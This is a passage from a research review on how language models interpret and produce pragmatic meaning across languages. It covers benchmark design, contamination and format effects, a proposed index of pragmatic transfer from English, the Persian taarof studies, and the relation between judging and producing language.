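Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, found the opposite tendency with a different kind of item, which keeps a question the same and changes only the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father asks his daughter, who is playing a video game. When a panicked student asks her classmates, it implies that she hasn't done hers. The wrong options are interpretations that would fit the same question in other situations, so a model can't succeed just by knowing what the question usually means.

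In the earlier tests, a model may interpret "Could you open the window?" as a request only because it has learned that sentences beginning "Could you" are requests. This method controls for that by putting the same sentence in different scenes. If the model's interpretation changes appropriately from one scene to another, it must be using the scene.

On 400 difficult items, the best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, compared with 88% for people. Some of its errors came from reading too much into a detail. In one scene, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but models tended to choose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Perhaps the models took "confidently" as a sign of condescension, while people assumed the sibling meant well.

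The 21-point gap partly reflects how Arai and Ren selected the items. They kept only those on which at least four of five people agreed, which guarantees a high human score. Then they chose difficult ones, including items on which people disagreed with models or with the answer GPT-4o had intended when it wrote the scene. On the difficult items, people's consensus matched GPT-4o's intended answer only 27% of the time. The items are good for finding where models and people differ, but they exaggerate how often they do. On the full dataset of 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82%.

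### Chinese and Indic languages

The eight models Cao and colleagues tested had similar average scores in the two languages, at 66.8% in English and 63.5% in Chinese. But models from Chinese developers scored higher in Chinese (70.7%) than in English (67.4%), while models from developers working mainly in English scored lower in Chinese (56.3%) than in English (66.1%). The interaction between a model's origin and the test language was statistically significant, and it remained so when Cao and colleagues left out any one model.

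Leaving out one model at a time can't rule out the influence of a whole family, though. Three of the four models in the second group were versions of Llama, and they lost between 11 and 15 points in Chinese. The fourth, Gemini, lost less than one. Cao and colleagues treat the result as descriptive because they couldn't separate a model's origin from its family.

A model may also score badly on a Chinese pragmatics test because its Chinese is poor. The coherence task is a rough check for this, since the model only has to judge whether two sentences form a sensible story. On the Chinese version, the two smaller Llama models scored 40% and 50%, no better than guessing, so their low scores on the other Chinese tasks are weak evidence of a problem with pragmatics in particular.

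The largest Llama's coherence score fell only from 80.8% in English to 75.8% in Chinese, but its score for maxims fell from 75% to 50%. Guessing would give 50% on coherence and 25% on maxims, so the model's margin over chance shrank by about a sixth on coherence and by half on maxims. This is some evidence of a specifically pragmatic weakness in Chinese, but it needs confirming because there were only 20 items on maxims. The next section discusses whether such a weakness comes from carrying over English norms.

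Test items adapted from another language may leave out conventions that the other language lacks. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 578 items that native speakers wrote from scratch in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Of the five models tested, Google's Gemma-4-31B did best, averaging 86% on the multiple-choice questions. Sarvam-105B, a larger model with dedicated training in Indic languages, scored 77%.

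All five models misinterpreted some of the same remarks. A Punjabi speaker who vows to bathe in the Ganges once his daughter is married is expressing relief at having fulfilled a great duty, but the models predicted a trip to the river. In a Malayalam example, a young relative at a wedding accepts a gift of money while protesting that it wasn't necessary, and the models interpreted the protest as a real refusal. When the models chose a wrong answer, they picked the literal one 59% of the time, compared with 33% expected from choosing randomly among the wrong options.

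Singh and colleagues distinguish their benchmark from tests of cultural knowledge because it requires models to reason about implied meaning in context. But a reader who has never heard of the vow can't infer its meaning from a short scene. The scores show that models misunderstand certain speakers of Indic languages, which matters to anyone who uses the models in those languages, but as with the taarof scenarios, they can't show whether the models lacked the cultural knowledge or failed to use it.

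### Which controls are missing?

To separate pragmatic competence from knowledge, a benchmark would need three controls: a measure of grammar, and checks that the model knows the relevant facts and understands the literal sentence. The table shows how far each benchmark meets these requirements.

| Benchmark | Grammar | Relevant facts | Literal comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | No | No | Literal option in most items |
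| PUB | No | Rough comparison between tasks | No |
| MultiPragEval | No | No | Separate questions on literal meaning |
| PILAPS | No | No | Literal option in most constructed and extended items |
| DRInQ | No | No, though topics need little specialist knowledge | The question's usual meaning is one of the options |
| VakyArth | No | No | Literal option in multiple-choice items |

Sravanthi and colleagues tried to rule out missing knowledge by comparing tasks. In one task, models had to work out what words like "here" and "you" refer to, which requires hardly any knowledge of the world. Models did no better on it than on tasks that do require such knowledge, so the researchers concluded that the models' main problem was pragmatic. But the tasks also differ in format and difficulty, and keeping track of who "you" is in a long conversation may simply be hard.

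Testing the facts behind each item directly would be better. For Charlie's oranges, a researcher could ask the model which fruit Florida is known for and where Charlie's uncle lives. A model that answered both correctly but still missed the hint would have failed at the inference. A grammar test in the same language would show whether the model was weak in that language generally.

Including a literal option among the answers checks comprehension only for models that choose it, not for those that make other mistakes. The literal option is also wrong in most of these items, so a model familiar with such tests could rule it out without making any inference. With four options, that would raise the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%. Wilson and Bishop prevented this in their test of implicature by including some replies that were meant literally. The separate literal questions in MultiPragEval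 serve a similar purpose, though they don't test the same sentences as the questions on implied meaning.

### How the format affects the score

A model may choose the literal option because that option repeats words from the utterance. In Charlie's case, both contain "uncle" and "Florida". Cao and colleagues suggest that such overlap may explain part of the models' tendency to choose literal options. If so, some errors that look like literal interpretation come from matching words. Hu and colleagues' items help to separate the two, because some wrong options repeat words from the story without giving its literal meaning. The best models rarely chose these options.

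PUB provides more direct evidence that wording influences models. In three of its tasks, models chose the meaning of a figurative sentence. In one version, a hint explained the right answer, and in another, a hint explained why the wrong answer was wrong. Either hint should help a careful reader, and people's accuracy differed by only about one point between the two versions. The models did about 20 points worse with the second hint, which shares more words with the wrong answer.

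Researchers can also score the same model in different ways. In multiple-choice prompting, the model receives labelled options and outputs one label. This penalises a model that has trouble linking labels to answers. In cloze scoring, researchers measure the probability the model assigns to the text of each option, adjusting for length. This may favour answers with common wording.

Sravanthi and colleagues used both methods on the open models, with and without worked examples, and reported each model's best result out of the four. This inflates the models' scores. If the four combinations were equally good and each result varied randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would be about 5 points too high on average. The human evaluators took the test in only one format.

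Singh and colleagues gave five models multiple-choice questions and a labelling task in four languages. The labelling task asked whether a statement follows from an utterance, contradicts it or does neither. Every model did worse on labelling in every language, even though the task has only three possible answers. Gemma averaged 86% on the multiple-choice questions and 43% on labelling. The multiple-choice options include the right interpretation, so the model only has to recognise it.

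The labels may also have caused confusion. When a teacher tells a pupil that he has "conquered a fort" by passing an exam, the benchmark labels the statement that he won a real fort a contradiction. A model that applies the labels to the literal meaning will answer that the statement follows. The models made this kind of mistake on 54% of the contradictions, and the scores can't show whether they missed the hyperbole or misunderstood the task.

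Other changes in presentation also affect scores. Models answered 76.5% of the Indic multiple-choice questions correctly in the languages' own scripts but 70.6% in Latin letters. More detailed instructions raised the small model GPT-5 Nano's score on the full DRInQ dataset from 41% to 73%, but made little difference to larger models. The 41% must have underestimated what GPT-5 Nano could do, but it may be closer to how the model would respond in ordinary use, since people don't usually get instructions on how to interpret a friend's question.

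### Contamination

As with published DCT items, a model may have seen a benchmark's items in training, a problem called contamination. Hu and colleagues posted a link to their items in 2022, and the constructed English items in PILAPS come from the same collection. Some of Gemini's 97.5% could therefore reflect memory. Gemini also scored 94.7% on the constructed items in Chinese, which were new adaptations, so its score there didn't depend on remembering the exact English text. It could still have recognised a joke or story in translation.

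The extended items carry a different risk. They use scenes from television comedies, and models may have memorised the transcripts, which are available online. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes to make them harder to recognise, but kept the wording of the dialogue. For irony and maxims, they wrote the answer options themselves, so knowing the script would not give a model the answer. For humour, the right answer is the next line of the script. Gemini's lead over native speakers was also greatest for humour, at 12 points in English and 18.5 in Chinese, compared with no more than 10 elsewhere. Memorised scripts could explain this pattern, but so could disagreement among people about which ending is funniest.

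## Do models carry the norms of one language into another?

A model that learned mostly from English may apply English norms when it writes Persian or Japanese. Researchers who study second-language learning call this pragmatic transfer, and they have a standard comparison for detecting it in people. The same comparison works for language models, with one addition. Existing studies show that models often miss the norms of other languages, but they include only parts of this comparison, so they can't yet show how much of the problem is due to transfer from English.

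### Transfer in language learners

In 1992, Gabriele Kasper distinguished two kinds of pragmatic transfer, which match the two sides of pragmatic competence. In pragmalinguistic transfer, learners assume that a wording is as forceful and polite in the new language as its equivalent is in their own. In sociopragmatic transfer, they carry over judgments about the situation, such as how much a person's rank should affect what they say to that person. Satomi Takahashi's *Transfer in Interlanguage Pragmatics* (2000) reviews the research on both.

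Carrying the norms of one language into another is called positive transfer when it helps and negative transfer otherwise. Shoshana Blum-Kulka found both among English speakers learning Hebrew. They successfully carried over imperatives and "why not" questions, because Hebrew speakers also use them to make requests. But they also used "can you" questions where the Hebrew version doesn't work as a request.

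To detect transfer, researchers compare three groups: native speakers of the learners' first language, native speakers of the language they are learning, and the learners themselves. If the learners use a strategy about as often as speakers of their first language do, while native speakers of the new language use it much more or much less often, that is evidence of negative transfer. If all three groups use it equally often, researchers usually infer positive transfer. This inference is weaker because, as Takahashi points out, following Kasper, the learners may have relied on universal ideas of politeness or on what they had already learned of the new language.

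Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz published the best-known study of this kind in 1990. They compared refusals by Japanese speakers using Japanese, Japanese speakers using English, and Americans using English. Takahashi and Beebe summarise the results in *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English*. Americans typically began with something positive, such as "I would like to", then expressed regret and gave an excuse. When the Japanese speakers refused an equal, they usually left out the positive opening in both languages. They also apologised more than Americans to people of higher status and less to people of lower status, and their excuses were vaguer.

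Takahashi and Beebe then gave a 12-item DCT to 80 people, including Japanese learners of English in Japan and in New York. In one item, they had to refuse an employee's request for a raise. Learners at every level opened with expressions of empathy like "I understand your situation", as people did in Japanese, but the Americans never did. In another item, a cleaning woman offered to pay for a vase she had broken. Japanese speakers tended to console her with philosophical remarks such as "Things with shapes eventually break", and most of the learner groups did the same in English.

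The learners in Japan transferred more than those in New York. Takahashi and Beebe divided the learners in each country into less and more advanced groups and compared the order of their refusals with the native patterns in all 12 situations. The order resembled the Japanese pattern in nine of 24 comparisons for the learners in Japan and three of 24 for those in New York.

Takahashi and Beebe also argued that fluent learners transfer more, because their English gives them "the rope to hang themselves with". A less advanced learner in New York declined an invitation to the boss's party with "I'm very very sorry, I can't go." A more advanced one was "very delighted and honored to be asked", which sounds Japanese in its formality. The evidence was mostly about tone, and the order of the refusals gave the claim little support. Maeshiba, Yoshinaga and colleagues, in *Transfer and Proficiency in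 Interlanguage Apologizing*, found that transfer decreased as learners became more proficient. The argument is still relevant to language models, because a model that writes faultless Japanese has all the vocabulary it needs to express American attitudes in it. Good grammar therefore does not prevent pragmatic transfer.

Satomi Takahashi criticises most of this research, including the 1990 study, for judging by eye whether two groups were similar. Bergman and Kasper's study of Thai learners' apologies was an exception. It used statistical tests and attributed 55% of the differences in strategy use to transfer.

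### An index of transfer for models

To apply the design to a model, researchers would choose a language, L, and give the same DCT to native speakers of L and native speakers of English, each in their own language. The model would answer in both languages. A model has no mother tongue, but English is the most likely source of transfer because it often makes up most of the training text. According to *How inclusive large language models can be?* (2025), a review of pragmatics in language teaching, other languages accounted for little more than 5% of the training data for Llama 3. The model's English answers are added to the learner design because a model may not behave like a native speaker even in English.

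A simple index can then show where the model's answers in L fall between the two groups of people. For any strategy, such as opening with an apology:

**transfer index = (model in L − natives in L) / (English natives − natives in L)**

Each term is the percentage of answers that contain the strategy. An index of 0 means the model uses the strategy as often as native speakers of L do, and an index of 1 means the model uses it as often as English speakers do.

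Suppose native speakers of L begin 80% of their refusals to a boss with an apology, English speakers begin 40% that way, and the model begins 50% that way when it answers in L. The index is (50 − 80) / (40 − 80) = 0.75, so the model is three quarters of the way from the L norm to the English norm. If the model begins 41% of its English refusals with an apology, it behaves much like an English speaker, and transfer is a plausible explanation. If it begins 50% of them that way, it may follow the same pattern in every language.

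Takahashi and Beebe's data show what values the index takes with real frequencies. The table gives the average number of times a person used each strategy across the 12 situations. English is the language being learned, so here 0 means American-like and 1 means Japanese-like. Both groups of learners lived in New York.

| Strategy | Japanese natives | American natives | Less advanced learners | Index | More advanced learners | Index |
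|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Dissuading the other person | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 1.50 | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 4.1 | 6.0 | −0.95 | 3.7 | 0.20 |
| Excuse | 9.9 | 9.5 | 7.7 | −4.50 | 9.2 | −0.75 |

For empathy, the index works as intended. The less advanced learners' score for direct refusals is well below 0, so they differed from Americans in the opposite direction from Japanese speakers. Takahashi and Beebe explain that these learners relied on "I can't" because it is simple. An index far outside the 0 to 1 range suggests that something other than transfer is involved.

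The scores for excuses mean very little because Japanese and American speakers made almost the same number of them. Dividing by such a small difference turns minor variation, including sampling error, into an enormous score. If each percentage in the invented example came from 50 independent answers, the standard error of the index would be about 0.22. If native speakers of L apologised in 50% of refusals instead of 80%, an index of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.9, making it too imprecise to be useful. Researchers should therefore calculate the index only for strategies on which the two native groups clearly differ.

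Averages can also hide a difference in norms. Suppose speakers of L apologise to a superior in 90% of refusals and to a subordinate in 30%, while English speakers apologise to both in 60%. The overall rate is 60% in both languages, so the index can't be calculated, even though speakers of L treat rank differently from English speakers. The index can instead be calculated separately for superiors and subordinates, or from the gap between the two rates. That gap is 60 points in L and zero in English, so a model with a gap of 15 points would score (15 − 60) / (0 − 60) = 0.75.

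### Taarof in English and in Persian

The benchmark of *taarof*, Persian ritual politeness, comes close to this design. Gohari Sadr and colleagues identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural sources and based role plays on these types. Each role play specifies a place in Iran, the roles of two people, some background and an opening remark, and the model has to reply. The researchers also wrote down the kind of reply that Iranians would expect, which the model is not shown. GPT-4 produced variations on the role plays, and five native speakers reviewed the whole set. Taarof is expected in about 70% of the scenarios and inappropriate in the rest.

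GPT-4 then judged whether each reply met the expectation, and agreed with human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50. The five models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text.

| Who answered, in English | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
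| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Each human group had only 11 members, but the groups differed greatly where taarof is expected. The models resembled the non-Iranians in both columns. They did best in scenarios about gifts and worst with requests and compliments. Gifts may have been easier because people in China, Japan and Arab countries also decline them at first, so the custom appears more often in training text.

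Many of the wrong replies were polite. When a professor pointed a student to the better chair, Llama 3 had the student thank him and take it, instead of insisting that the professor sit there. Non-Iranian people made similar mistakes. One participant wrote "Excuse me? I said no!" in reply to a host who kept offering a piece of chocolate after being refused.

Some replies matched taarof but relied on a stereotype about men and women. GPT-4o gave the expected kind of answer in 43.6% of scenarios when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when it was a man, although the expectation was the same. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, the model insisted on paying because "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal".

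The models did much better in scenarios that called for taarof when they were prompted in Persian. DeepSeek V3 improved from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points and Claude gained 25.2, while Llama 3 and Dorna gained 12.8 and 11.0. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues removed the mention of Iran from the English prompts, the three larger models scored about the same, but Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna lost 4.5. The larger models had evidently learned a good deal about when to decline an offer, but mentioning Iran in an English prompt wasn't enough to make them apply it.

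DeepSeek V3 scores 1.14 in English and 0.33 in Persian on a rough version of the index that uses accuracy instead of the frequency of a strategy, and non-Iranians instead of English speakers. The human participants answered only in English, so the Persian score depends on the assumption that they would have done about as well in Persian. If that assumption is roughly right, DeepSeek V3 was much closer to native speakers than to non-Iranians when it answered in Persian.

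Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, found a similar difference with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered 600 questions about personal problems from an advice forum, either in one of 12 languages or in English "as a native speaker" of that language. The native-language answers, once translated into English, were more formal, more concrete and more attentive to people's feelings. The English role-play answers used more positive words but recommended confrontation more often. Won and Hu had no answers from real speakers, so they couldn't tell which method came closer to local norms. But the difference makes it unsafe to test how well a model follows Korean norms by asking it in English to act Korean.

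#### Teaching a model taarof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also tried to improve Llama 3. Twelve worked examples in the prompt, one for each topic, raised its accuracy from 37.2% to 57.6% where taarof was expected. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of suitable replies raised it to 59.0%. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, raised it to 79.5%, nearly the level of native speakers.

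A model that learned to decline everything could score well on these scenarios, but it would do worse where taarof was out of place. This model's accuracy in those cases rose after both kinds of training, so it had not learned to decline everything. Judging by the percentages, the test contained only 27 such cases, so the rise from 63.0% to 70.4% after preference training amounts to two more correct answers, which is too few to show that the model's judgment improved in them.

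Gohari Sadr and colleagues interpret the gain from 12 examples as a sign that Llama 3 already had some of the relevant knowledge. This is plausible, but the examples may also have taught the model the custom. Even after further training, the model had trouble with less obvious forms of taarof. For example, a grandfather asked what his grandson thought of a holiday destination. The grandson was expected to hold back his opinion and let his elders decide, but the model suggested two other destinations.

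### Translating emails into Japanese

Translation can easily carry one language's norms into another. Takahashi and Beebe tell a story about President Nixon, who asked the Japanese prime minister to limit textile exports. The prime minister replied, "Zensho shimasu", which the interpreter translated literally as "I'll take care of it". Japanese politicians use the phrase as a polite refusal, and Nixon was angry when Japan did nothing.

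Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five emails into Japanese using three different prompts. American employees of a technology company had written the emails as messages from a subordinate to a supervisor: a request, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you. In the first prompt, the researchers asked only for a translation. In the second, they said that the email was going to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a respectful, natural-sounding tone. In the third, they added detailed advice on Japanese business etiquette, including forms of address and standard opening phrases.

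With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the first names and added an honorific suffix. It switched to surnames when the prompt mentioned the Japanese supervisor, and with the etiquette advice it also used job titles. American expressions that take agreement for granted, like "Thank you very much for your understanding", appeared four times in the originals, twice in the translations from the plain prompt, and never in the other translations. The number of intensifiers, mostly in apologies and thanks, rose from 7 with the plain prompt to 12 with each of the other prompts. Directness hardly changed.

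All three sets of translations left out nearly all the personal pronouns, as Japanese speakers normally do. GPT-4.5 followed this convention of Japanese sentence structure without being told about the reader, but it used American forms of address until it was given that information. One would expect this difference if grammatical competence carried over to a new language more easily than social judgment.

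One objection to that interpretation is that a translator has to stay close to the original. The plain prompt didn't mention that the reader was Japanese or senior to the writer, so keeping "Dear" and a first name may have been faithful translation rather than poor judgment. The detailed prompt mentions job titles, so using them shows only that the model can follow instructions. The middle prompt provides the best evidence of what GPT-4.5 could work out for itself, though even that prompt asked for respect.

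Fifty native Japanese speakers rated the translations for politeness, directness and formality on a seven-point scale. The averages were 5.52 for the plain prompt, 5.72 for the one that mentioned the supervisor and 5.83 for the one with etiquette advice. Both longer prompts scored significantly higher than the plain one but didn't differ significantly from each other. Most readers evidently didn't consider a first name with a suffix a serious error. Tenzer and colleagues didn't include emails that Japanese employees had written themselves, so we can't tell from the ratings how far any of the translations fell short of the native baseline. A DCT in Japanese would also avoid the problem of faithfulness, because the model would have no English text to follow.

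### Transfer in models' grammar

Researchers have studied transfer more rigorously in grammar, where they can control what a model learns and when. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small models, each on one of 15 first languages and on English as a second language. The models started learning English either at the same time as the first language or after a quarter, half or three quarters of the training. The researchers also trained models of the same design on English alone for comparison.

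They tested the models on 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model was correct if it gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Positive transfer was the share of pairs that the bilingual model got right and the English-only model got wrong, and negative transfer was the reverse. The two can cancel out in overall accuracy, which doesn't change if a first language helps with 5% of the pairs and interferes with another 5%.

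First languages whose sentence structure differs more from English caused more negative transfer, and this correlation was stronger the later English was introduced. Its magnitude was 0.37 when English was there from the start, which wasn't statistically significant, and 0.74 when English came last. In another test, Issam and colleagues placed a first-language translation of the acceptable sentence just before each pair. Translations into German, French or Spanish tended to help, while those into Japanese, Korean or Thai tended to interfere.

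Two models trained on the same language from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, so part of the measured transfer is probably noise. The relationship between transfer and linguistic distance is better evidence, because noise wouldn't vary with distance.

Kasper pointed out that a human learner's success might come from a first language or from general ideas of politeness. The English-only model avoids this problem because a model that has seen only one language can't have transferred anything from another. If a Persian-only model declined offers where taarof was expected, a bilingual model's success there could be explained without transfer from its other language. Companies' current models have no single-language counterparts to compare them with.

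Grammatical and pragmatic transfer may also follow different patterns. German is close to English in sentence structure, but Satomi Takahashi cites a study in which German speakers complained more directly than Americans and carried this habit into English. A model trained mainly on German might therefore learn English grammar more easily but still complain too bluntly in English. If grammatical transfer depended on how similar two languages' structures are, and pragmatic transfer on how similar their speakers' manners are, that would be strong evidence of a dissociation between the two kinds of transfer.

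### What else could make a model seem English?

A high transfer index would show that a model's answers resemble those of English speakers, but not why. The table lists four possible reasons and a control for each.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from English | Train similar models with different dominant languages | Answers in L move towards the norms of whichever language is dominant |
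| A general assistant style | Compare the model's English answers with those of English speakers | The model has the same habits in both languages, and English speakers don't share them |
| Missing cultural knowledge | Ask about the norm separately, then state it in the prompt | The model can't describe the norm, but follows it once told |
| Translated training data | Train one model on original text in L and another on text translated into L | Only the second model's answers seem English |

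Transfer from English would explain why models accept offers as readily as non-Iranians do. It might also explain why the models that did worse in Chinese than in English on PILAPS came from developers working mainly in English. Models use some of the same internal features for informal register in several languages, so habits learned in one language could carry over to another. But models also adjust their politeness to the language. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), models playing buyers softened 45% of their face-threatening remarks in English and 52% in Korean. Models playing sellers softened 4% in English and 12% in Korean. Judging whether these increases match Korean norms would require figures for Korean negotiators.

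Other differences don't look like transfer from English. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how models respond to questions containing factual errors, and found that five of seven models used more praise in Hindi than in any other language. Americans are known for paying compliments, so we might expect a model that brought American habits into Hindi to praise people about as much in Hindi as in English. Four of the models were also less likely to contradict the error explicitly in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English.

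Researchers could use taarof, the Persian etiquette that includes declining gifts at first, to test whether models carry over norms from their dominant training language. They could train one model mostly on English and another mostly on Japanese, and give both the same smaller amount of Persian. Japanese etiquette also involves declining gifts at first, so if models do carry norms over, the mostly Japanese model should handle gifts better in Persian. The models would have to be large enough to play a role in a conversation, so this experiment would cost far more than a test of grammar.

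An assistant style is easy to mistake for transfer. If a model refused harmful requests in Korean as bluntly as the models Li and colleagues tested, it might seem to be following English norms when it was really following its developer's training. Expressions of empathy can be mistaken for transfer too. In Takahashi and Beebe's study, learners who began an English refusal with "I understand your situation" were showing Japanese influence. ChatGPT also used this phrase often in Chen and colleagues' study, but it is unlikely to have learned the habit from Japanese.

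Missing knowledge can't explain all the errors in the taarof study, since the larger models did much better in Persian. Models are more likely to lack knowledge of customs that are less widely discussed, or that belong to languages with little text online. Asking a model about a custom only partly tests whether it has knowledge of it, because a model may follow a norm in Persian that it can't describe in English.

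Translated training data could produce the same errors without any transfer inside the model. If much of the Persian text a model is trained on is translated from English, it will contain many characters who accept tea the first time it is offered. A model that does the same would be reproducing its Persian training data accurately. *How inclusive large language models can be?* argues that English-centred and translated data distort the pragmatic norms of languages such as Italian, but it is a critical review, not an experiment.

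There is better evidence that models write text that resembles translation. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on human writing to distinguish original texts from translations, then applied it to texts by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 in German, Spanish, Greek, Pashto and English. The models' texts had some features of translation in every language, but fewer in English. Since English text can't have been translated from English, its score gives an idea of how much of the effect comes from the way models write in any language. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) proposed ways of comparing models' vocabulary and sentence structure with people's.

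These methods measure the form of a text. Valentini and colleagues' classifier used features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of function words like "of" and "the". A Persian reply could match original Persian writing on all these features and still accept an offer of tea too soon for Persian etiquette.

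## Does judging what is appropriate predict saying it?

Most pragmatics benchmarks are listener tasks, so their scores predict how a model will speak only if models that judge well also speak well. People are often better at one than the other. Many smaller models recognise suitable wording more reliably than they produce it, but the strongest models tested do well at both and are sometimes better at producing it. The relationship between judging and speaking also matters for scoring, because researchers increasingly use models to rate answers to discourse completion tasks.

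### Knowing a rule and using it

A learner can know that a refusal needs softening and still open with a flat "No", as Takamiya's student did. Learners can often explain the norms they are trying to follow. In *Cognitive Processes of ESL Learners in Pragmatic Role-Play Tasks in Academic Settings*, a graduate student says he tried to "keep it somewhat formal, but informal at the same time" with a professor, because professors were friendlier with students than in his own culture. This metapragmatic knowledge doesn't guarantee that his wording had the right level of formality.

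*Motivation and Second Language Pragmatics* examines awareness and production in 154 Japanese learners of English. Learners who were keener to communicate noticed more requests of the "I am wondering" type, but their motivation was not associated with how well they produced appropriate language. Whatever made them more attentive apparently didn't improve their own speech. This evidence is indirect, since noticing a form is not the same as being able to state a rule about it.

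Learners may also base their judgments on an incomplete rule. *A scoping review of EFL learners' interlanguage pragmatic development* cites research on emails between students and faculty, in which advanced learners justified their judgments mainly by formality and structure and often overlooked the relationship between sender and recipient. A learner who does this could judge most emails correctly and still write too stiffly to a professor she knows well.

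### The same items in both roles

In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested 14 models as listeners, judging language, and as speakers, producing it. They used the same items for both roles in three settings.

The first setting was false presuppositions. "How old is the current king of France?" assumes that France has a king, and a good answer points out that it doesn't. The prompts were in German and covered politically sensitive subjects, and the models answered them as speakers. As listeners, the models read a prompt, its false assumption and an answer, then labelled the answer as accepting the assumption, not accepting it, or unclear. Sieker and Zarrieß took the speakers' answers and their human labels from two earlier studies, which limited this setting to three models.

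The second was antipresuppositions, which arise when a speaker uses a weaker word than the context calls for. "A sun" is odd because it suggests there are several. As speakers, the models filled a gap in a short German story by choosing between "the" and "a", or between "both" and "all". As listeners, they judged whether the completed sentence was appropriate.

In the third setting, deductive reasoning, speakers filled in a missing colour so that a conclusion followed from a set of statements. Listeners judged whether a given conclusion followed. The table shows accuracy in the second and third settings for eight of the models.

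| Model | Word choice: judging | Word choice: producing | Deduction: judging | Deduction: producing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% | 41% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% | 47% | 50% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 100% | 78% | 54% | 57% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 98% | 42% | 54% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 60% | 56% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 45% | 51% | 3% |

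Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models are substantially better listeners than speakers. This is true of word choice, where ten of the 14 models did better at judging (listening) than at producing (speaking). But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time and still misjudged 14% and 18% of the finished sentences, respectively. On deduction, listeners had no general advantage. Six models did better at judging, six did better at producing, and two scored the same on both.

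Some of the lowest scores reflect the answer format. Sieker and Zarrieß asked for a single word or label and could not score anything else. Only 5% of Claude's judgments on deduction were usable, and the published figures imply that all of those were correct. None of Qwen-3-14B's productions were usable, so its 54-point gap does not show that it reasons better as a listener than as a speaker.

Guessing also explains part of the listeners' advantage. On one set of false presuppositions, Mistral-7B rejected the false assumption in only 2% of its answers but labelled 33% of answers correctly, the rate expected from guessing randomly among three labels. GPT-4o's results are more informative. On the set of false claims, it rejected the assumption 38% of the time and labelled 63% of answers correctly. On the set of false scenarios, it did slightly better as a speaker (84%) than as a listener (78%).

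### Does a correct judgment go with a correct answer?

Two accuracy scores can't show whether a model succeeds on the same items in both roles. A model that scores 50% as a listener and 50% as a speaker might get the same half right each time, or opposite halves. Sieker and Zarrieß therefore calculated a conditional difference:

**conditional difference = P(correct production given correct judgment) − P(correct production given incorrect judgment)**

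A value of 100 percentage points would mean that the model produced the right answer whenever it judged the item correctly and never otherwise. A value of 0 would mean that whether it judged an item correctly doesn't help predict whether it produced the right answer.

For example, GPT-4.1's published percentages on deduction fit 180 items, of which it judged 73 correctly and 107 incorrectly. It correctly completed 71 of the 73 items it judged correctly (97.3%) and 53 of the 107 it misjudged (49.5%). The difference is about 48 points, so a correct judgment was a good sign that GPT-4.1 would also find a valid colour.

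That doesn't mean judging well helped GPT-4.1 answer well. Some deductions are easier, and a model will tend to get those right in both roles. GPT-4.1's judgments were also worse overall than guessing, which would give 50% on a true-or-false question.

In most word-choice comparisons, models chose the right word less often for items they judged correctly than for items they misjudged. GPT-4o chose it for 64.4% of the items it judged correctly and 100% of those it misjudged. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that recognising a violation may interfere with producing the right word, but a preference for the word "a" could give the same result.

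Suppose a model fills 100 gaps, half of which need "the" and half "a", and always writes "a". As a listener, it judges all 50 of the "the" items correctly but only 40 of the "a" items. It therefore produces the right word for 40 of the 90 items it judged correctly (44%) and for all ten that it misjudged. The conditional difference is −56 points, although within each kind of item, what the model writes does not depend on its judgments.

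Sieker and Zarrieß's results for each word resemble this example. Most models were much better at producing "a" than "the". When judging, they were almost perfectly accurate where the story required "the" but sometimes accepted "the" where it required "a". Calculating the difference separately for each word would show whether any real interference remains.

The scoring of false presuppositions creates another problem. A speaker's answer counts as correct only if human annotators labelled it a rejection, and a listener's judgment counts as correct only if it matches the human label. A listener that called every answer a rejection would therefore be right exactly when the speaker was, and would have a conditional difference of 100 points without any ability to judge. GPT-4o had the highest conditional difference on the false scenarios, at 94 points. It may have leaned towards calling answers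 rejections, since 97.1% of the answers it labelled correctly were rejections, compared with 3.0% of those it labelled incorrectly.

The measure provides no information about GPT-5, the strongest model. GPT-5 produced the right word every time, so its conditional difference for word choice had to be 0. On deduction, it made no incorrect judgments, so the difference could not be calculated.

### Is this a test of pragmatics?

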